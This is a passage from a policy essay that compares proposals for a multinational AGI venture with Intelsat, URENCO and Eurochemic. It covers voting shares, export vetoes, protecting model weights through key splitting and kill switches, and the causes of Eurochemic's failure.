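As a safeguard, MacAskill's main proposal also requires two-thirds of the founding members to agree to any major decision. With nine founders, the United States would have to persuade five of the others, and any four could stop it. This check is substantial and works no matter who buys the shares. But the draft treaty in the appendix omits it and requires only two-thirds of the vote share. If governments signed that text, the United States could start with the power to choose the lab, deploy a model, release its weights,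 declare another country not in good standing and amend the treaty, all without any ally's support.

This looks like an oversight that one sentence would correct, but it shows how easily a voting rule can fail when founders set percentages without asking who will hold the shares. The 1964 Intelsat agreement avoided this mistake by requiring a fixed number of votes on top of the largest member's, so the United States could never meet the requirement alone, however large its quota became. The 1971 agreement avoided it by requiring at least four governors.

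Even with the safeguard, MacAskill's founders would have less power than Intelsat's governors. At Intelsat, all the governors but three could adopt a policy that the largest member opposed. Under MacAskill's rules, the other countries can never have more than 48 per cent, so they can block some decisions but can't adopt any without the United States. They could therefore stop a model from being released, but they couldn't pause a training run that had already begun. Pausing isn't on the draft's list of major decisions, so presumably it would be decided by an ordinary majority, which the United States has.

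The venture's policy on when to pause would need two-thirds of the votes, which would give the allies influence over it if the safeguard applies. They should insist on agreeing the policy before the first training run, because afterwards a failure to agree would leave the United States free to continue. It would also make sense to let a minority of founders, say any three, order a short pause of perhaps sixty days. MacAskill wants an AGI monopoly largely because it would make pausing possible, so it is odd that his voting rules let one country decide whether to pause.

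Intelsat's sixty-day rule, which lowers the voting requirement after a deadline, would need more care. It works well for budgets or chip orders, where delay is expensive and a mistake is usually survivable. For the release of a model, it would reward a government for waiting until the others' veto expired.

The draft also has no rule for a founder that can't pay its share. If the founders divided their 15 per cent equally, New Zealand would hold 1.9 per cent and owe about $19 billion for a trillion-dollar training run, roughly 7 per cent of its annual national income. The next run might cost ten times as much. Under Intelsat's 1964 terms, New Zealand could decline to pay more than it had originally promised, but whoever paid instead would take over part of its quota. In an AI venture, the United States would usually be the one to pay, so each new generation of model would shift votes towards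 the richest member. The founders could avoid this by separating votes from later contributions, at least for major decisions. A country that couldn't afford the next run would then receive less of the profit but keep its say over safety.

### If AI use set the shares

Applying Intelsat's formula to AI would give the United States a much smaller share than MacAskill does. In a sample of conversations with its Claude chatbot in August 2025, Anthropic found that about 22 per cent came from the United States, 7 per cent from India and just under 4 per cent from Brazil. The United States also held 22 per cent of Intelsat in 1999. Anthropic's figures are only a rough guide, because they cover one company's product, which it did not offer in China, and AI use has grown a great deal since.

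If every country where people used Claude belonged to the venture, and the 1971 rules applied, the United States, India and Brazil would together have slightly less than a third of the votes. They could block a decision if one more member with about 1 per cent joined them. The United States would be by far the most important member, but it would have to compromise constantly.

A smaller venture would suit the United States better, because shares depend on use by members rather than by the whole world. If the members accounted for only half of all conversations, the American share would double to about 44 per cent and the 40 per cent cap would apply. The United States would then have a good reason to keep out heavy users such as India, which is awkward for a venture meant to serve as many countries as possible.

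The result also depends on how use is measured. Intelsat measured it in money, and a similar rule for AI would favour countries with large companies that pay for the most expensive models. It is harder to decide which country the use belongs to. If a German hospital buys software from a Californian firm, and the software sends thousands of requests a day to the venture's model, the use could be assigned to either country. A rule that assigns use to the customer who pays the venture would count it as American. Since so many software companies are American, this rule could bring the United States much closer to a majority than a count of conversations suggests.

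If AI does most of the work of developing better AI, the venture's own lab may be the largest user of its models. Counting that use towards votes would give extra votes to whichever country hosted the lab. Intelsat's agreement excluded some kinds of use from votes but still counted them towards capital. An AI treaty could do the same with internal research and use by armed forces.

Governments might also run models just to gain votes. Under Intelsat's rules this would be expensive, since a member that used more had to pay both higher charges and a larger share of the capital. But pointless AI requests are far easier to generate than pointless international telephone calls, and a rich government might pay almost any price for an extra 5 per cent of the votes on AGI.

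The rule that members trade shares at book value would make this temptation stronger. Suppose the members have spent $1 trillion, and the resulting models would be worth $5 trillion to investors. A country whose share rises from 3 to 4 per cent would pay $10 billion for something worth $50 billion. The countries that took the early risk would lose the difference. Book value worked for Intelsat because its return was meant to stay close to the cost of borrowing, so nobody expected the shares to be worth much more than the satellites. Early investors in AGI would want a far higher return, so the founders would need an independent valuation, or a rule that bases votes, but not ownership, on use.

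A more basic objection to giving votes to users is that a country with few AI users would still suffer if the venture lost control of a model or someone stole the weights. The heaviest users would also have the most to lose from a pause. Use seems a reasonable basis for votes on prices, capacity and customer service, where Intelsat's board mostly applied it. For decisions about deployment and safety, the founders would do better to count countries as well as use, as in MacAskill's rule on the founders' consent.

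The United States would probably refuse to start with 22 per cent of the votes, or even 44. It might accept 52 per cent at first, with a switch on a fixed date to votes based on measured use, which is close to what happened at Intelsat. The allies would have to write the date and the method of counting into the first treaty, since in 1971 a change of formula still needed American consent.

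## Keeping sensitive technology under control

URENCO had three equal partners, so it never needed a voting formula like Intelsat's. Its founders' difficulty was selling enriched uranium while keeping anyone else from learning how to build the centrifuges that produce it, because the same machines can make material for bombs.

Gas centrifuges can enrich uranium for either power stations or bombs. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction, according to World Nuclear News' *Urenco expansion plans to fuel nuclear growth* (2026). Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier. A centrifuge spins uranium gas very fast, so the heavier form collects near the wall and the gas closer to the centre becomes slightly richer in uranium-235. Operators pass the gas through many centrifuges in turn until it reaches the level they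 want, usually 3 to 5 per cent for a power station and about 90 per cent for a bomb. Enriching natural uranium to 4 per cent takes roughly two-thirds of the work of enriching it to 90 per cent, so a country that makes its own reactor fuel has already done most of the enrichment work a bomb requires.

The industry measures uranium enrichment in separative work units, and a bomb takes about 5,000. At the end of 2012, URENCO's plants could supply 16.9 million units a year, in principle enough for more than 3,000 bombs (Hibbs and Rengifo 2013, *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?*).

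Before 1970, the United States and the Soviet Union had a near-monopoly on uranium enrichment (Bannink, *URENCO 1970‒2020*). Britain had enriched uranium for weapons at Capenhurst until 1962, using an older method that consumed far more electricity than centrifuges. By the late 1960s Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany each had a centrifuge programme and expected a boom in nuclear power. A joint company would give them a bigger market and a single research budget. It probably also made West German enrichment easier for its neighbours to accept, 25 years after the Second World War.

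URENCO has existed since 1971, but the Dutch, British and German enrichment businesses did not merge until 1993. Nieuws.nl's *Duitsland wil belang in uraniumverrijker Urenco kopen* (2026) dates the company from that merger.

### What the Treaty of Almelo reserves to governments

The three governments signed the treaty in March 1970, and it entered into force in July 1971. Its text, printed in the UK government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), gives each state or a company it nominates the right to an equal part in the joint enterprise.

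In exchange, Article III stops each state from running or helping a rival commercial centrifuge business. A state that wants to start new research for commercial use must first offer it to the joint enterprise. If the enterprise doesn't accept within four months, the state may go ahead, but it must then offer the results on fair terms and wait up to another four months before using them.

In return, the enterprise must do its best to meet every order from customers in the three countries, and it has to meet them if the customer's country supplies any extra finance needed. Without this rule, a state could give up its own programme and then have to wait behind other customers. MacAskill's draft treaty for an AI project has no equivalent. It offers countries access to models but doesn't set an order of priority for when computing power runs short.

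Article II lists what the Joint Committee decides unanimously. The board has the rest.

| Subject | Joint Committee of governments | Company board |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | Exports of uranium or equipment beyond the three countries | Prices, customers and marketing |
| Plants | Where to put major installations | When to expand, and how to run them |
| Technology | Secrecy rules, and any transfer or licence beyond the three countries | Research that the governments don't jointly fund |
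| Ownership | Who takes part, and changes to the founding documents | Dealing with the existing shareholders |
| Finance | Main contracts, until the first 350 tonnes of yearly capacity | Budgets, borrowing and later contracts |

The last row shows how far the governments meant to step back. In the units above, 350 tonnes is 350,000 a year, about a fiftieth of URENCO's capacity in 2012. The committee checked the company's big contracts while the company was tiny, then left financial decisions to the board. URENCO says its board sets strategy and investment, has its own audit and pay committees, and delegates daily management to executives. It says those executives meet the Joint Committee from time to time.

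Requiring unanimity works well for exports, because nothing can be exported unless all three governments agree. It works less well for tightening security, because the government least concerned about security can block measures the other two want. An AI treaty could require every founder's consent to release model weights, because a release can't be undone, but let a majority order stricter security.

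The remaining articles deal with misuse. Article V binds the governments to common rules on classification and secrecy. Article VI commits them not to let the technology help any state without nuclear weapons acquire them, and to ensure that the joint enterprise doesn't make weapons-grade uranium for bombs. Article VII provides for inspections, known as safeguards, to verify that they keep these commitments.

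Any government can leave after the first ten years by giving one year's notice (Article XV), but the provisions on secrecy, misuse and inspection continue until the governments agree on replacements. If the governments can't settle a dispute themselves, it can go to arbitration unless one of them objects on security grounds, so the most sensitive disputes may never reach an arbitrator.

### A thief and a customer

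Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined an Amsterdam engineering firm that served URENCO's Dutch partner in 1972. In 1974 he translated secret German centrifuge documents into Dutch at the Almelo plant. At the end of 1975 he left for Pakistan with designs and the names of suppliers, and Pakistan then bought many of the parts from European firms. Hibbs and Rengifo trace secret nuclear programmes in Pakistan, Libya and Iran to this theft. Iraqi agents also obtained centrifuge technology in the 1980s.

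No vote in the Joint Committee could have stopped Khan, who worked for a subcontractor and read material his employer gave him. The treaty's list of reserved matters did not guard against that. The governments have since tightened their protection, and from the mid-1990s at the latest they have shared a single system for protecting data, backed by counterintelligence and police.

The committee's veto had more effect on exports. In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil nuclear reactors, and URENCO was to supply enriched uranium for them. Brazil had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many Dutch politicians wanted firmer guarantees about the plutonium in the used fuel. Britain and West Germany were ready to go ahead but needed the Dutch vote. The Dutch government gave way in 1978, the year tens of thousands of people demonstrated in Almelo.

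In this dispute, the Netherlands, as the smallest partner, could use its veto to delay the sale and bargain over conditions, but refusing outright would have meant a serious quarrel with two allies that were also its business partners. The partners in an AI venture with a rule like Almelo's would have this argument over every doubtful customer, and the venture would have far more customers than URENCO. The founders could keep the veto for decisions about which countries to supply, and let the board handle individual sales to countries they had already approved.

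### New treaties for new countries

When URENCO wanted to build outside its three home countries, the governments wrote another treaty each time.

| Treaty | Governments | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Almelo, 1970 | UK, Netherlands, West Germany | Founding URENCO |
| Washington, 1992 | The three and the United States | A URENCO plant in the United States |
| Cardiff, 2005 | The three and France | A centrifuge company shared with the French |
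| Paris, 2011 | The four and the United States | A French-owned plant in the United States, never built |

The Treaty of Washington applied Almelo's conditions to the American plant, which opened in New Mexico in 2010. The *Treaty of Paris* (2011) left that arrangement in force and covered other plants.

The French company Areva wanted to replace its old enrichment plant with centrifuges, and URENCO had the best ones. URENCO moved its centrifuge knowledge into a separate firm, the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), and the Treaty of Cardiff allowed Areva to buy half of the new firm. ETC designs and builds centrifuges for both URENCO and Orano, Areva's successor, which compete to sell enriched uranium. The European Commission approved the deal on condition that the two owners didn't use ETC to exchange sensitive commercial information.

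ETC has its own committee of four governments, which also decides unanimously. The treaty, reproduced in the UK government's *Collaboration in Centrifuge Technology* (2007), requires the governments to ensure that owning shares in ETC, directly or indirectly, gives nobody access to classified information. Each country names a security agency. If classified information goes missing, or the agency reasonably suspects that it has, the agency must promptly tell the other three, investigate, and report what it has done to prevent a repeat.

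This separation makes possible the black box arrangement, in which a host country gets working centrifuges without access to the knowledge needed to build them. In principle, the technology is also closed to URENCO and the French company, which run the plants, but Hibbs and Rengifo found some "gray" areas. American nuclear regulators received design information because they needed it to judge whether the New Mexico plant was safe. A few people at URENCO's American subsidiary also received some, as did workers who assembled centrifuges for the plants.

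An AI venture could borrow this structure more easily than Intelsat's. Forethought's 2025 paper notes that Intelsat gave its members free access to inventions and technical data. Giving members the same access to the weights of a dangerous model would be reckless. Under the Cardiff rule, a pension fund or a small country could own part of the venture without having access to the weights. The lab that trained the model would be in ETC's position. It would need the strictest supervision but would also be the hardest part to supervise, because the governments would depend on it to explain what it was doing.

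### The sale that failed

By 2013 most of URENCO's owners wanted to sell. Britain was selling public assets to reduce its debt, and the German utilities E.ON and RWE had less use for an enrichment company after Germany decided in 2011 to phase out nuclear power. The Dutch government had preferred to keep its one-third stake, but in May 2013 it agreed to sell if certain conditions were met.

The Dutch wanted the three governments to approve every shareholder and the size of each holding, and to be able to veto later share sales and take away a shareholder's votes. They also wanted power over the appointment of directors, including the right to dismiss any who put security or supply at risk, and oversight of new enrichment contracts. Officials from the other countries and potential buyers told the Dutch that nobody would want shares on these terms. The sale never went through, and URENCO still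 has the same owners.

Hibbs and Rengifo thought a sale was unlikely to spread the technology, because the treaties make governments responsible for the secrets and shareholders have no seat on either committee. They were probably right about the secrets. But the Dutch government's conditions suggest that, after more than forty years on the Joint Committee, it didn't think its treaty powers were enough without shares. Events in 2026 gave some support to that view.

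### Britain asks for help with submarine fuel

On 29 June 2026, URENCO announced that the British government had asked it to help re-establish a supply of fuel for military reactors. British submarines run on weapons-grade uranium. Britain has relied on the United States for it since 1962, but the United States no longer produces any, and future supplies look uncertain.

It may seem odd that a treaty with a ban on weapons-grade production allows this. *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026) goes through the text and finds three gaps:

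- The ban covers uranium for nuclear weapons, and submarine fuel isn't a weapon.
- The ban on rival plants covers only commercial ones, so Britain could build a separate military plant.
- The promise not to help countries acquire nuclear weapons protects against countries that didn't have them by 1967, and Britain did.

According to the analysis, a separate plant with ETC's centrifuges is the most practical route. Neither of the governments' committees has an explicit power to refuse centrifuges to a member, but the other countries could still block the supply through ETC's shareholders by telling their representatives how to vote. That would be an internal company matter, so the public might learn very little about it.

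On the same day, the Dutch foreign minister told parliament that URENCO was obliged to cooperate. The minister said that when the partners founded URENCO, Britain had reserved the right to use the technology for national defence. It is unclear whether anyone recorded this reservation at the time. Germany made no public statement at first, and in August Wyputta (2026) was still asking in *Deutscher Urananreicherer* whether Berlin could veto the plan.

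Two private utilities hold Germany's third of URENCO, which put the federal government in an awkward position. It had a vote on the Joint Committee, but the committee apparently had no power over the request. Owning shares might have given the government some power, but it had none. In November 2026 German newspapers reported that it wanted to buy the utilities' third. taz's *Ausstieg aus dem Atomausstieg* (2026) describes the motive as geostrategic, and Stenlund's *Tysklands energiplan* (2026) cites a report that Berlin wants to secure European control over a company central to Britain's nuclear deterrent. Critics see the purchase as a step into the nuclear arms race, according to Wyputta's *Atomare Rüstung* (2026). The government and the utilities declined to comment.

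Buying the shares would give Germany a direct say on matters the treaty doesn't cover. Germany could use this to restrain Britain or to help it, and the reported motive doesn't show which it would do.

The founders of an AI venture should expect the same kind of request, probably much sooner than 56 years after signing. MacAskill's draft avoids one of Almelo's gaps, because its limit on outside training runs applies to both military and commercial projects. But it includes very little about what members' armed forces may do with the venture's models. Its promise to respect outsiders' sovereignty does not rule out intelligence work, weapons design or defensive war. Members will disagree about these uses, and if the treaty doesn't name them, the country with the data centres and the biggest army will probably decide which are allowed.

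### Profitable under supervision

The reported price for the German third is €4 billion, which would value the whole company at about €12 billion. URENCO has made money despite strict controls. It earned €248.5 million on revenue of €2.1 billion in 2025, according to its *Full year 2025 audited financial results* (2026).

Urenco's revenue fell to €645 million in the first half of 2026, from €830 million a year earlier, mainly because of the timing of deliveries. Orders rose to €27.3 billion, about thirteen times its 2025 revenue. Urenco's *Half year 2026 unaudited financial results* (2026) attributes part of this growth to electricity demand from data centres and AI. The company's enrichment capacity has grown little since 2012, but it now plans to add capacity of 4.6 million separative work units a year by 2036, over a quarter of its 2012 capacity. It has more than 50 customers and the largest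 enrichment capacity among the mostly rich countries of the OECD, according to World Nuclear News' *Urenco reports order book at record levels*.

These figures are encouraging for an AI venture, but URENCO has an advantage that an AI company would lack. URENCO's customers can use enriched uranium without learning anything about centrifuges.

### Copying weights and copying centrifuges

Khan's theft helped Pakistan greatly, but the country still had to find special steel, buy or make thousands of precise parts, build a plant and learn to keep the machines from breaking apart. Producing weapons-grade uranium took several years, even with Khan in charge, which gave Western governments time to notice and to block some of the purchases.

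A thief with model weights could skip most of this. A trillion weights take up one or two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Many companies and governments already have the chips to run a model of that size. The first copy can be working within days, and each further copy costs almost nothing. The owner may not notice the theft, because the original is still there.

| | Centrifuge designs | Model weights |
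|---|---|---|
| What the thief still needs | Factories, materials, skilled engineers | Chips and electricity |
| Time until use | Years | Hours or days |
| Chance of noticing | Purchases and buildings give clues | A careful copy may leave no trace |
| How long the theft stays useful | Decades | Perhaps a year or two, until better models appear |

The last row is somewhat reassuring, because a stolen model soon falls behind unless the thief can improve it, whereas Iran was still using centrifuges derived from Khan's designs decades after the theft. This may not hold for AGI, because a model that can do AI research could help the thief build its successor.

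Secrets about training methods are a separate problem and resemble centrifuge designs more closely. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for AI. One of them, by the philosopher Toby Ord, argues that key ideas would leak even from a project as secretive as the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, leaving rivals close behind. If Ord is right, good security for the weights would protect a lead of only months. This matters for MacAskill's plan, which relies on a lead long enough to allow a pause.

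Chips are the part of AI most like centrifuges, since they are physical, extremely hard to make, and available from only a few suppliers. A venture that loses control of its model weights can still limit the damage if its members control who has enough chips to run them on a large scale.

The simplest black box for AI is to keep the model in the operator's data centre and let customers send it questions over the internet. They get answers without access to the weights. The protection is imperfect, because a customer can collect a huge number of answers and train an imitation on them. Customers also depend on the operator, which some members would join the venture to avoid.

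### Splitting the key

Forethought's 2026 paper suggests a way for several countries to hold the model weights without trusting any single country. If this is technically feasible, the project would encrypt the weights and distribute parts among the nine founding members. Two-thirds of the founders, or six, would have to agree to decrypt them.

The mathematics for this is old and reliable. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a secret so that a chosen number of people can recover it and any smaller group learns nothing. Suppose the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph. Each person gets one point on the line. One point is useless, because lines in every direction pass through it, but any two people can draw the line and read off the secret. For a threshold of six, the designer uses a curve that takes six points to determine:

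y = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

Here s is the secret and the other five coefficients are random numbers. Each of the nine founders receives one point, and any six can combine their points to solve for s. It would make sense to split the weights' short decryption key this way and to keep copies of the encrypted weights in several countries.

The rule counts founders equally, so six allies could unlock the weights without the United States, which would be paying for more than half of the project. Washington would hardly accept that. The designers could instead require the American share plus any five others, although the United States could then stop everyone else from unlocking the weights.

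The technical flaw is more serious. Encryption protects weights in storage, but chips need the decrypted weights to train or run the model. Training changes the weights constantly, and once customers are using the model, it runs all day in many places. If the United States hosts half of the computing power, as MacAskill proposes, a decrypted model will be running there most of the time. An American government that wanted to take over would copy that model rather than the encrypted version.

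Special hardware can narrow this gap by decrypting the weights only inside the chip, so that the data centre's operators never see them. The sealed centrifuges in New Mexico work in much the same way, but they only have to resist curious operators watched by inspectors. The chips would have to withstand a government with excellent laboratories and physical possession of the machines. Splitting the key is still worth doing, mainly to guard against thieves and against one member quietly taking a stored copy, but it is not a reliable way to stop an open seizure.

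### A kill switch for every founder

MacAskill also wants every data centre to have a kill switch that the leaders of all founding countries can use, in case the United States tries to take full control after AGI arrives. The paper doesn't say whether one leader could shut everything down alone.

If one leader can use the switch alone, that leader has more power than anything in the voting rules provides. New Zealand could stop the whole project for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a trade dispute, and hackers would need to break into only one of the nine governments. If all nine have to agree, the switch can't be used against the United States without its help. Letting any three founders act together seems a reasonable compromise, since the same three could then enforce a short pause.

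A switch that sends a stop signal is easy to defeat because the host can cut the cable. A better design would require the chips to receive a new digital permit every few hours and make them stop without one. If the host seized the building, it couldn't use the chips until its engineers found a way around the lock, and the allies would have that time to respond. However, a host that already had a copy of the weights could still run it on other chips, so the switch would have to be combined with limits on how many unlocked chips each member has outside the project.

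URENCO has nothing this drastic. Its members depend on each other for centrifuges through ETC. That dependence gives them some influence over a partner that breaks the rules, but the plants keep running in the meantime.

### Does a joint project leak more?

MacAskill concedes that having more actors could make information security harder. Some critics think this is enough reason to reject the idea. If each site has an independent 5 per cent chance of a serious leak each year, nine sites have a 37 per cent chance of at least one.

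Khan's case supports the critics. He worked in the Netherlands, but he was given German documents to translate because the two countries were pooling their work. This gave him access to both countries' designs. Similarly, Klaus Fuchs came to Los Alamos with the British delegation and passed secrets of the wartime atomic bomb project to the Soviet Union. But the American physicist Theodore Hall also passed secrets to the Soviets, so an American-only project would have leaked too.

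Defenders reply that member countries have less reason to steal from the venture or to build their own models, some of which might have weak security or even be open for anyone to download. This is a fair point about members, but it has little bearing on China and Russia, which would be the most capable thieves, if they stay outside.

Control of the technology depends mostly on how many people and places have access to the model weights, and the founders can keep that number low even if the project has many members. URENCO's owners come from three countries, and almost none of them can see a centrifuge design. An AI venture could likewise have nine founders and dozens of investors but only one development team, with security staff from several members monitoring both the engineers and each other.

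This would leave most members unable to judge the safety of what they own. They would need an arrangement like URENCO's grey areas, in which a few cleared inspectors from each founder could test the models on site and report their conclusions without taking anything away.

MacAskill wants to spread data centres among the founders. Each extra site makes it harder for the United States to seize the project, but also gives spies another target. Two or three well-guarded sites outside the United States would provide most of the protection against seizure and be much easier to secure than eight.

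## Binding shareholders who run rival plants

The Treaty of Almelo stopped URENCO's governments from backing a rival centrifuge business. Eurochemic's founders had no such rule, although France already had a reprocessing plant and other members were planning their own.

Used reactor fuel still contains most of its uranium, along with plutonium that formed in the reactor. A reprocessing plant dissolves the fuel in acid and separates the uranium and plutonium from the waste so they can go into new fuel. The material is intensely radioactive, so Eurochemic's plant had forty sealed cells with concrete walls up to a metre and a half thick. Plutonium can also be used in bombs. In the late 1950s, Britain and France were the only European countries with reprocessing plants, according to Belgoprocess' *Eurochemic*, a history by the company that now runs the site.

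Governments wanted more such plants because they expected to run short of energy. The Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Projet de loi portant approbation de la Convention* (1958) cites a forecast that by 1975 Europe would have to import energy equal to 300–500 million tonnes of coal a year, compared with the 476 million tonnes that all of Europe's mines produced in 1954. Belgium also had uranium in its colony of Congo and strong chemical and metal industries. The Eurochemic convention entered into force in July 1959, and Spain joined the twelve founding countries that year. Britain stayed out, mainly because it already had experience of its own, according to the Swedish government's bill to approve membership, *Kungl. Maj:ts proposition nr 59 år 1958* (1958).

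### Rights to knowledge, but no duty to buy

Eurochemic started with $20 million of capital, divided into 400 shares. France's atomic energy agency and the West German government held 17 per cent each, Belgium and Italy 11 per cent each, and Sweden 8 per cent. Seven smaller shareholders held the other 36 per cent.

Intelsat later based shares on use, but Eurochemic's founders ignored how much fuel each country would send. They treated the venture as half business and half research centre, divided the business half of the capital equally, and divided the research half by national income. (Portugal's 1.5 per cent is too small for this formula, so they must have made exceptions.)

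The board had fifteen directors with one vote each, and any shareholder or group with 5 per cent of the shares could claim a seat. Any government in the Special Group could veto a new plant. France and Germany together could also block any increase in capital, which required a two-thirds majority of the shares.

Neither the convention nor the statutes obliged shareholders to send fuel. Shareholders did have the right to receive research results, obtain licences on the company's patents, and send trainees at their own expense. The board could normally stop a shareholder from passing this knowledge on, but it could not stop a government or public body from giving it to a firm for use in its own country.

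Sweden was open about how it would use these rights. It was planning its own plant at Studsvik, which would cost 30 million kronor and have half of Eurochemic's intended capacity. Membership in Eurochemic cost only 8.3 million kronor. Studsvik was due about a year after Eurochemic's plant, so Swedish engineers could learn from the joint project in time. The government didn't want to depend on Eurochemic, because a blockade could cut Sweden off from its plutonium, but it hoped to send Eurochemic enriched fuel that Studsvik couldn't handle.

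### Eight years of operation

| | Plan of 1957 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | 1961 | 1966 |
| Capacity | 100 tonnes a year | At most 60 tonnes a year |
| Members' funding | $20 million | $35.75 million |
| Staff | 400–450 | 378 at the opening |

Construction began in July 1960 and King Baudouin opened the plant in July 1966, although Belgoprocess says that training staff and finishing the installation took another two years. By the end of 1974 the plant had treated 181.5 tonnes of natural and low-enriched uranium, a little over half of it from commercial reactors. It had also recovered 1,363 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from 30.6 tonnes of research-reactor fuel. In total it treated about 25 tonnes a year, less than half its capacity. Some of the gap was technical, because reactors used fuel elements of different lengths and alloys, and the operators waited until they had collected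 enough of one kind before starting a run.

The founders expected the plant to lose money at first. They forecast running costs of about $10.5 million and income of $3.5 million over the first four years, with the members' capital covering the difference. When costs rose, the members and their private partners, mainly electricity companies, put in more. Construction was supposed to cost $12 million. Belgoprocess describes the first $21.4 million as the construction budget, but this is close to the original share capital, which was also supposed to cover early losses.

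Eurochemic closed its plant at the end of 1974 for economic reasons, according to its *Activity Report 1981* (1982). It was to hand over the site to a Belgian company or public body under a convention with Belgium that took effect in October 1978. Belgium wanted the option of restarting the plant for its own fuel, and about 190 people maintained it for a decade. The site passed to Belgoprocess in 1984, and Belgium gave up on reprocessing there a year later. Eurochemic had meanwhile spent years treating its own waste, and its liquidation lasted until 1990.

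France and Germany were still shareholders in Eurochemic at the end of 1981, although Belgoprocess says they "quit the partnership" soon after the plant opened. They may have lost interest, but the members that actually left were the Netherlands, in 1975, and Turkey, in 1980. A stricter rule on withdrawal would therefore not have restrained France and Germany, the members that mattered most, because they could compete with Eurochemic while remaining shareholders.

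### Why the business failed

The historian Jean-Marc Wolff wrote the standard account, *History of the Eurochemic Company, 1956-1990* (1996), for the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, which had sponsored the company. In its summary in the book, the agency blames the plant's small size and competition from national projects.

The evidence on size is strong. In the 1970s a plant for 1,500 tonnes a year needed less than twice the capital of one for 300 tonnes, and its cost per kilogram was well under half, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 23 December 1975* (1976). Eurochemic had a fifth of the smaller plant's capacity. Britain's Windscale site had a nominal capacity of 1,500 tonnes, a minister told parliament (Hansard, 1976), though this included types of fuel that Eurochemic wasn't competing for.

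The plant was small partly because its founders gave up room to grow so they could open it sooner. They had considered a Danish site where it could have grown from 100 to 1,000 tonnes a year. They picked Mol in Belgium instead, where they expected existing buildings to save time, even though their own experts wouldn't recommend the site for a larger plant because of the radiation risk. The plant still opened five years late.

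Too little fuel made the cost problem worse. The Commission estimated that about 80 per cent of a full reprocessing plant's costs were fixed, so a half-empty plant would spend 1.8 times as much on each kilogram. Yet fuel was available by the time Eurochemic closed. For 1975, the Commission expected European power stations to need reprocessing for about 135 tonnes of oxide fuel, the type used in most modern reactors. All of it would come from seven Eurochemic member countries, and it was about twice what the plant could take. This was a forecast, and demand had been smaller in the 1960s, but it suggests that the company lacked commitments more than potential customers.

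A duty on shareholders to send fuel would have been hard to write, because governments and atomic agencies held most of the original shares, while utilities owned much of the fuel. Governments would have had to bind their utilities too. Many could have done so, since central or local authorities controlled most utilities, but that control also made it easy to steer utilities towards a national plant.

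Some members avoided commitments because of national plants, though not all of these plants were running in time to take Eurochemic's customers. The Commission listed only 40 tonnes of yearly capacity for oxide fuel in Europe in 1975, at Karlsruhe in Germany. The new French capacity at La Hague was due to start in 1976 and the British plant at Windscale in 1982. So utilities deciding where to send their fuel, and governments deciding whether to pay for a bigger Eurochemic, were partly comparing Eurochemic with plants that did not exist yet.

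Rivals' low prices probably hurt Eurochemic as well, but the evidence is indirect. Public authorities had paid for most of the rival plants and all their research, so those plants could charge less than the full cost. Eurochemic also had public money, but raising more capital required agreement among governments that were paying for its competitors, whereas France could approve a subsidy on its own.

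In October 1971 the large reprocessors (British Nuclear Fuels, France's atomic energy agency and the German company KEWA) set up United Reprocessors to sell their services jointly. They agreed to offer oxide reprocessing only through the new company, to limit the British and French plants to 800 tonnes each, and to delay a large German plant until those two were full. They also guaranteed that the British and French plants would have enough work to fill at least 80 per cent of their capacity in the German plant's first year, and 90 per cent after that. Tony Benn, Britain's energy secretary, described the arrangement in Hansard (1977) as a flexible way of sharing potential business to make the best use of capacity.

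The French agency was also one of Eurochemic's two largest shareholders, yet it had promised a competitor an exclusivity that it had never promised Eurochemic. The promise covered operating plants, not holding shares, so the agency could honour it and still keep its stake in Eurochemic.

United Reprocessors probably damaged a mid-1970s plan to replace Eurochemic's plant at Mol with one that would handle 300 tonnes a year, starting in 1981. The partners had already planned to fill 1,600 tonnes of capacity between them, and their agreement committed them to try to recruit anyone else who invested in a European plant. United Reprocessors came too late to explain why Eurochemic was short of work in its first five years.

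The first plant's small size and the lack of fuel commitments look like the main causes of its difficulties, and they reinforced each other. A larger plant could have been much cheaper per kilogram, but no sensible government would pay for one without knowing that fuel would come. France, and later Germany, were unwilling to give that assurance because of rival plants. Low prices and the 1971 agreement mattered less, since the first plant would have struggled without them.

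### A success as a school

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *EUROCHEMIC 1956-90* says Eurochemic made an outstanding contribution to nuclear chemistry, particularly by training specialists, but couldn't create a joint industrial policy. Its early employees later took important jobs in nuclear companies and international organisations. The agency was Eurochemic's parent, so it isn't neutral, but the company did train people and share the technology, as its founders intended.

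The plant also became a place to learn how to dismantle a reprocessing plant. After a trial on two small buildings, Belgoprocess began dismantling the main one in 1990. Its workers cut out the metal with plasma torches, shaved contaminated concrete off the walls, then checked every surface twice, three months apart. The aim was to clean the building until it needed no further radiation controls (Walthéry, Gilis and colleagues, 2005, *Experience and Developments from Decommissioning of the Former Eurochemic Reprocessing Plant*). Belgoprocess estimates that 64 per cent of the contaminated material could be reused in ordinary industry. The plant had run for eight years, and demolition began only in 2008, 34 years after it shut down.

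Members might have got much of this more cheaply from a laboratory. The founders' plan assigned about 250 of the 400–450 staff to the commercial side, and a smaller pilot plant could also have trained chemists. But specialists need to practise on real radioactive fuel, and Eurochemic's plant gave them good practice because it took almost every type of fuel in Europe, although this variety raised its costs.

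Eurochemic may have trained its own competitors in Germany, which had no reprocessing plant in 1957. By 1971 four German firms, including the chemical companies Bayer and Hoechst, owned the pilot plant at Karlsruhe. They agreed to do any further reprocessing only through KEWA, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 23 December 1975* (1976) on that company. Italy also had a small pilot plant. Eurochemic's training can't account for competition from Britain, which never joined, or from France's first plant, which was older than the company.

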